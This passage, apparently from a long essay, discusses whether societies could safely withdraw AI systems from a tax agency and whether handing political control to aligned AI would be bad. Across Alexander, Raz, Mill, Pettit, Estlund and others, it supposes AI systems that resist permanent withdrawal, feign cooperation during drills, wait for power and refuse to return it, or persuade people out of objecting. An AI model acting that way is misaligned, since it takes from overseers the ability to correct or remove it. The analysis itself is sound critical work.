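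A withdrawal drill would provide evidence about this risk. The agency could stop using the system's decisions in one region for two weeks, without warning the officers, and let the system run in the background for comparison. The drill would measure how many returns people could process and how many errors they made. It would also show which banks and other agencies depended on the system, and whether anyone was sure who could order its withdrawal.

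With the staffing assumed in the previous section, 40 assessors could handle 400 of the 12,000 returns that arrive each working day. If they started with the largest taxpayers, the state might still collect much of its revenue for a while, so the backlog might not be a disaster. Officials would find it much easier to plan for this before an emergency than during one.

Companies have sometimes been forced to work without their computers. In June 2017 malicious software disabled the computers of the shipping company Maersk. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff had rebuilt the network in ten days and meanwhile handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand. Maersk still employed people who knew the business, but an institution might not after years of delegating work to AI. EU law now requires banks to test their plans for leaving critical outside computing services, but a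 bank can pass by moving to another supplier, in which case software may still do the work.

A failed drill is stronger evidence than a successful one, because a success may not carry over to a permanent, nationwide withdrawal. A region running a drill can borrow staff from other regions, which would be impossible if the whole country withdrew its AI systems at once. An AI system that would resist losing its authority permanently might also cooperate with a two-week interruption, so the first critical try that pessimists describe could still be to come.

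### From small authority to large

A system's good record deserves some weight. Employers promote people who do well in junior posts, and banks raise the credit limits of customers who repay their loans. AI companies reason similarly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think current models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. The limitations it lists include the possibility that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

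The inference is sound when the larger job consists of more decisions of the same kind and people learn of mistakes soon enough to correct them. The larger job also shouldn't increase what the system could gain by misbehaving or what outsiders could gain by fooling it.

The tax agency's move from drafting decisions to deciding routine cases meets most of these conditions. The returns are the same, and officers had compared thousands of drafts with their own judgement. The record gives much weaker support for letting the system design the audit rules, because that is a different task and a bad rule might take years to show up in the revenue figures. The support is weaker still for the budget forecast, because the forecast affects the system's own computing capacity.

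When an AI system earns a good record with little authority, few outsiders have much reason to attack it. Claudius, a shopkeeping agent, became fairly reliable with honest customers but remained vulnerable to people who set out to trick it. The reward for tricking it was a cheap tungsten cube, but tricking a national tax system could save someone millions.

Before each extension, a director could require both a good record on similar decisions and a recent drill that the staff had passed. This would have been easy at the agency's second step, because the officers who had been reading every draft still worked there.

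## Whether handing control to well-aligned AI would be bad

Suppose the tax agency's system had a perfect record, the staff had passed every drill, and the system really did pursue the public good. Some people would then see little reason to limit AI control to taxes. In a handover, a society would deliberately give AI systems lasting control over its direction. Most of the dangers described so far come from losing control by accident or to the wrong system, and a successful handover would involve neither. In the autumn of 2026, people inside and outside the AI companies argued about whether such a handover would still be bad.

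### Scott Alexander's case for handover

The best-known defence is Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover*, which appeared on Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Government is a service to the people it governs.
2. People may automate a service when machines perform it better.
3. An AI system that was capable enough and fully aligned would govern better than people do.
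4. People who put human interests first could therefore reasonably put such a system in charge.

The first premise is the most disputed. A government provides services, but it also decides which services people get, who pays for them and who goes to prison. Someone who dislikes her accountant can hire another, but she has to obey a tax law even if she dislikes it. A defender could point out that each voter alone would lose little, since one vote among millions gives her almost no say over the law today. But voters would together lose the power to remove a government.

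The second premise is easy to accept where people agree on what "better" means, as they do for reading X-rays, but harder to accept for questions like how heavily to tax the rich. An AI system aligned in the wide sense would need good moral judgement as well as technical skill, and people who disagree about morality would also disagree about whether it had that judgement.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, Alexander distinguished "handoverism" from "successionism", the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of Earth even at the expense of human interests. He said that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism. Handoverism puts human interests first but holds that aligned AI in positions of control may serve them best. One successionist, the writer Ginevra Davis, has argued that humanity's purpose may be to create its own successors,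 but objections to her view don't automatically apply to Alexander's.

Alexander gave five versions of handover, which Parekh lists as "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The names suggest very different amounts of power. Kemalism is the ideology of Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The Turkish army removed several elected governments in its name but later let civilians govern again. A president holds a single office, while a parliament divides power among many members. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves the rest to them.

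"God" goes furthest. Alexander imagined that people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned. In that case, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and he suggested prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thought this was the version he favoured, but she was not sure she had understood him correctly. She found it hard to learn what a handover would look like in practice. The most concrete account she knew of was *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the most prominent people in AI safety.

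### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about handing control to AI often go wrong because the two sides have different arrangements in mind. Someone could welcome an AI with the limited role of a night watchman and be horrified by one with the power of a god. These arrangements can vary in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | How much power? | Can people take it back? | Did people choose it as a whole? | One AI or many? |
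|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax agency after its fourth step | One function | Yes, at a cost | No | One |
| AI that sets interest rates under a ten-year law | One function | Yes | Yes | One |
| Critch's production web | Most of the economy | No | No | Many |
| Alexander's "God" | Everything | Only if the AI allows it | Yes, if they had all agreed to it | One |

People are often confused about how much power would be handed over. On 25 November the news site Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought superintelligent AI should take over some decisions from humans. Critics said this would put people on a slippery slope to losing their free will. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, called this framing uncharitable, because anyone who uses an AI programming agent already lets it make some decisions. But the critics' worry is reasonable, even if their description was unfair,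 because the tax agency did slide from handing over small decisions to handing over large ones.

It also matters whether people choose an arrangement or drift into it. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, remarked that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal. If roon is right, a society might vote on a handover only after most of it had already happened, and voters who rejected it could have no practical way to act on that decision.

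Parekh's *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Decides?* (2026) describes a range of possible decision-makers, from a single AI, through a few companies and one or two national governments, to billions of AI systems. Parekh would prefer billions of systems working for eight billion people to one or two in charge of everyone. Spreading power widely would make a single flawed system less dangerous, but it would not guarantee people an equal say, since a rich person could run a million agents and a poor person might have none. The systems' interactions could also still produce results that nobody had chosen.

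### Raz on when people should defer

The strongest philosophical support for handover comes from Joseph Raz's book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which does not mention AI. Raz thought that authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. On his test, an authority normally has a rightful claim to someone's obedience if she would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by deciding for herself. For example, a patient who wants to recover will probably do better on the dose her doctor prescribes than on one she picks.

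Raz added that a directive should replace a person's own judgement instead of being one more consideration to weigh. An example shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose a person gets 80% of a series of yes-or-no decisions right and an AI system gets 95% right, with independent errors. If she always follows the AI, she will be right 95% of the time. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, she will be right 80% of the time, the same as if she had never consulted it. They disagree on 23% of the decisions, and the AI is right in about 83% of those. So even when she has her own opinion, she would do worse by trusting it over the AI's, unless she had some sign that the case was unusual.

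An AI system that was wise and honest enough could pass Raz's test on many subjects, perhaps more easily than any existing government. But Raz's account supports a series of limited transfers more than it supports Alexander's "God", because he held that authority varies by person and by subject. An expert pharmacologist might not be bound by official judgements on drug safety, since she knows more about it than the government does. Raz also excluded matters on which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing whom to marry is an obvious case, and choosing what kind of society to live in may be another.

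A supporter of handover could reply that a truly aligned AI would respect these limits and leave such choices to people. It might, but the AI would still decide where the limits lay, and people who disagreed could not overrule it.

### Whether people would rule worse

How bad handover looks depends on the alternative. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (Tom Davidson, 2025) argues that an AI system might well make a better ruler than a person who used AI to seize power. People fall far short of their own moral standards. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can choose what they reward in AI systems and can monitor them far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. Davidson also thought extreme concentration of power among humans was much more likely than gradual disempowerment.

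Davidson was comparing two kinds of takeover, so the argument applies to handover only indirectly, but it is stronger there. If an AI system seized power, that would show that something had gone wrong in its training, whereas receiving power by consent would give people no such evidence.

The danger from people could be considerable, since AI could replace the soldiers and officials a would-be dictator now needs. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post by the LessWrong user nonplus (2026), estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government, and routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. These figures mix gut feeling with a simple model, so they show little more than how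 seriously one careful writer takes the danger.

Whether a handover is better than keeping people in charge depends heavily on how bad the human alternative could be. As an invented example, suppose shared human rule is worth 100, rule by a tiny group 20, a good handover 90 and a bad one 0. With a 23% chance of rule by a tiny group, keeping people in charge has an expected value of 0.77 × 100 + 0.23 × 20, or about 82. A handover has a higher expected value only if the chance that it goes badly is below about 9%. If rule by a tiny group were worth 60, keeping people in charge would be worth about 91, and even a handover certain to go well would be slightly worse.

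The best reply to Davidson is that a handover might not prevent human dictatorship. Somebody has to train the AI system and write its instructions. A president who wanted to rule for life could install a system loyal to himself and claim that he had handed power to a wise and neutral one. People would have to verify whose interests the system served as well as how well it served them, and the president's own officials might be in charge of the inspection.

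### Mill and the good despot

John Stuart Mill considered a very similar proposal in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). People often said that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if they could be sure of a good monarch. Mill thought this was badly wrong, even if the monarch had "superhuman mental activity" and managed everything well. He argued that the monarch's subjects would become a "mentally passive people". Those with no part in deciding public questions would have no reason to think about them, and people who could do nothing for their country would stop caring about it.

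*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), a hostile response to Alexander, describes something similar on a small scale. A friend of Zhou's who had never tried to improve on the best computer-assisted run through the video game Pokémon Blue asked Claude to do it, and had a world record after a couple of days of prompting. Zhou felt much the same about this as about Alexander's vision of a benevolent ruling AI. The friend got the record without acquiring the skill that used to be necessary for one, and Mill feared that a well-governed people would likewise have good laws without learning how to make them.

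Defenders of handover can reply that politics is only one way for people to develop their abilities, and that few use it now. Most citizens vote every few years and put far more effort into work, family and hobbies. With an AI system running the country, they would have more time for music, science or neighbourhood affairs. If Mill meant that people under absolute rule never achieve much, he overstated the effect of politics on character, since Haydn and Mozart both lived under monarchs.

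Another of Mill's arguments is harder to answer. Suppose the good despot allows a free press, and public opinion turns against one of his decisions. If he gives way whenever that happens, he is no longer a despot, but otherwise he has to suppress the opposition or accept a permanent quarrel with his people. An AI ruler would face the same choice, but it could also try to change people's minds. If it was very persuasive, it might never have to give way or use force, and nobody could then tell whether people had freely agreed.

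### Pettit and the kindly master

Philip Pettit's objection applies even if people flourish. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considered a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only because the master happens to allow it. Pettit called this domination and concluded that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in her life at will. Everyone would be in the slave's position under Alexander's "God", however good the AI was.

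One reply is that a fully aligned AI differs from a kind master, because the master could stop being kind, whereas the AI's good character would be fixed. Pettit would not accept this, because he thinks people must control the power they live under, and its reliable goodness alone does not give them that control.

Thomas Simpson offered a more damaging reply in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). In any democracy, a large enough group of citizens could band together and oppress the rest. If having the power to interfere is enough for domination, everybody is already dominated and handing control to AI would change nothing. Pettit can answer that an unorganised crowd is not a master until it organises, while an AI ruler would be organised from the start.

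Pettit's objection is much weaker if people can revoke the transfer. A population that could contest the AI's decisions and remove it from office within a year would control it much as voters control a government. But this would hardly count as a handover, because people would still control the direction of society.

### Estlund on knowing better

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones, but he denies that this knowledge gives them the right to rule the rest. His reply to those who think it does is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a dinner guest may know better than her hosts how to raise their children, but this doesn't give her the right to send the children to bed.

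Estlund holds that any justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view among the people it governs. Rule by experts fails this test because reasonable people can always doubt the experts. A well-educated elite might share biases that nobody has yet identified, and these could do more harm than its education does good. Some evidence supports the same doubt about AI systems, since every model in the salary experiment described earlier overvalued AI jobs.

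Raz and Estlund disagree about whether a person's refusal can block an AI's authority over her. A follower of Raz could say that if obeying the AI helps her act on her own reasons, her refusal is a mistake, and it would be odd to let a mistake block that authority. Estlund's position is more persuasive where people disagree about what the reasons are, as they do on most political questions, while Raz's is more persuasive on technical questions, such as how much chlorine to put in drinking water.

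Defenders of handover can also reply to Estlund that people could vote for it. The AI would then rule because voters had authorised it, and its wisdom would only be their reason for doing so. This answers Estlund's objection far better than an appeal to wisdom does. But the AI would still lack the consent of those who voted against it, people in other countries and people not yet born, and if the transfer were permanent, none of them would have a chance to reverse it. Teslo similarly complained that she could not see where the consent of most of humanity was supposed to come in.

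### Whether anyone could know enough

All these arguments assume that the AI is well aligned. Alexander's condition was that people had satisfied themselves of this, and Teslo doubted that they ever could. Bensinger and colleagues would reject the assumption for any superintelligent AI built with present methods.

People need much better evidence to justify a permanent transfer of control than one they can undo. Suppose a successful handover has a value of 10, and a failed one has a value of −1,000 if it is permanent but −50 if people can reverse it. The permanent transfer is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 1%, while the reversible one is worthwhile below about 17%. But reversibility protects people only from failures that don't involve deception, because a system that was waiting for a chance to take power could refuse to give it back.

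The longer an AI rules, the stricter the requirement becomes. The AI would presumably be updated or replaced, and each new system would have to be as good as the last. If the chance of its goals being seriously corrupted were only one in a thousand each year, the chance of avoiding this for a thousand years would be about 37%. A superintelligent ruler would also have options that people have no concepts for. Testing it on familiar choices might reveal little about how it would handle unfamiliar ones, and it is unclear what "aligned" would mean where people have no view.

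The best reply is that people are not reliable either. Human values have changed enormously in a thousand years, few states have lasted that long, and voters have never verified a president's character to anything like this standard. AI systems might also help check one another, although they often make the same mistakes. Delay also means more deaths, because about 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that a superintelligent AI might cure.

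The point about disease is weaker than it looks, because an AI system can design drugs without governing anyone. Society could get much of the benefit by delegating tasks to AI while people kept the power to decide what the tasks were for. Only the benefits that come from AI governing, such as ending wars or preventing a dictatorship, are reasons to give it political control, and these would require the strongest evidence of its good character.

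### The dispute in November and December 2026

Teslo's essay came out on 11 November, about three weeks after she moved to San Francisco. It opens with someone at a large AI company calmly telling her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but that he saw no other option. She estimated that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies held some version of this view, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them. Her estimate was not based on a survey, and it seems to include people who are resigned to handover as well as people who want it. Williams repeated the figure in December as the share of the community that "supports handover", which is a stronger claim.

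Five days later, in a post that reached a much wider audience, the investor Bill Gurley urged everyone who thinks about AI to learn the word "handoverism". On 19 November, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has many members in AI safety, had become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Dean Ball's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website, claimed that people in the field quietly agree on handover. The alignment researcher Jan Leike rejected that claim at about the same time as Williams made his argument. Such a consensus is hard to prove or disprove because the people who supposedly share it have not said so.

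Dario Amodei responded to Axios on the day its report appeared. According to Castro, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted humans to "surrender human free will" to AI. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide faster, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning for talking about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its report.

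Some people doubted Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. He had once named the Culture, the society run by benevolent AI "Minds" in Iain M. Banks's novels, as the closest picture of a good future. Zhou pointed to a 2023 Anthropic slide describing a future "utopia ruled by God in a box". On 5 December Williams said it was reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from other Anthropic leaders' more explicit statements. One of those leaders, the co-founder Tom Brown, had said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff".

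Mowshowitz examined the record and reached the opposite conclusion about Amodei, because the disavowal matched every other public statement by Amodei that he could find. The slide came closest to contradicting it, but it was not Amodei's own statement, and Mowshowitz doubted that the company had fully approved it. Mowshowitz's reading of Amodei's public statements is the better one. A person can enjoy novels about a society run by machines without wanting to live in one, and Brown could expect a handoff without thinking it a good idea. Neither side has good evidence about what Amodei privately thinks.

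Sam Altman also spoke against handover in November, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, where he made the "terrible idea" remark mentioned earlier and said that people had to stay in control even as AI systems became more capable. In September, as Castro reports, he had warned the UN Security Council that such systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". A general promise to keep people in control is hard to enforce, because nobody can say exactly when a company has broken it. AI companies could in principle agree on something firmer, such as a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability, which they would raise only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. But such a limit would not have protected the tax agency, which lost much of its control to a system that needed no superhuman ability.

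### Whether there is a stable alternative

Mowshowitz dislikes handover, but in his article of 4 December he argued that every alternative he had seen, except not building superintelligent AI at all, was either worse or too unstable to last. He thought that most company leaders know people don't want a handover, and that they talk about democracy in the hope that someone, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the details later.

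Mowshowitz examined several plans, including one from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to keep control by monitoring AI systems closely. In this plan, aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz thought Barak's post was excellent for its type, and agreed that people would quickly lose control on the present course. But the plan requires a cap on the pace of AI progress, and Barak did not know a good way to set or enforce one.

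Mowshowitz's objection is serious. People who keep a veto over their AI systems act more slowly than rivals who have given theirs up, as the boards find in Critch's production web scenario. But the same objection applies to the ban he prefers. It would have to survive the same rivalry between companies and states, and would fail if one of them could build superintelligence in secret. If governments could enforce a ban, they could probably enforce some weaker rules too, such as a requirement that people be able to take back any function they delegate.

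Handover may not be stable either. If one country gave its government to an aligned AI and its rivals did the same, each AI would face the competition that had pushed the human governments into handing over control. Each might have to put winning ahead of its people's other interests, however much it cared about them. Unless the AIs were better than people at making and keeping agreements, which they might be, a handover would end the rivalry only if a single AI governed everyone, which is the version Mill, Pettit and Estlund give the most reason to refuse.
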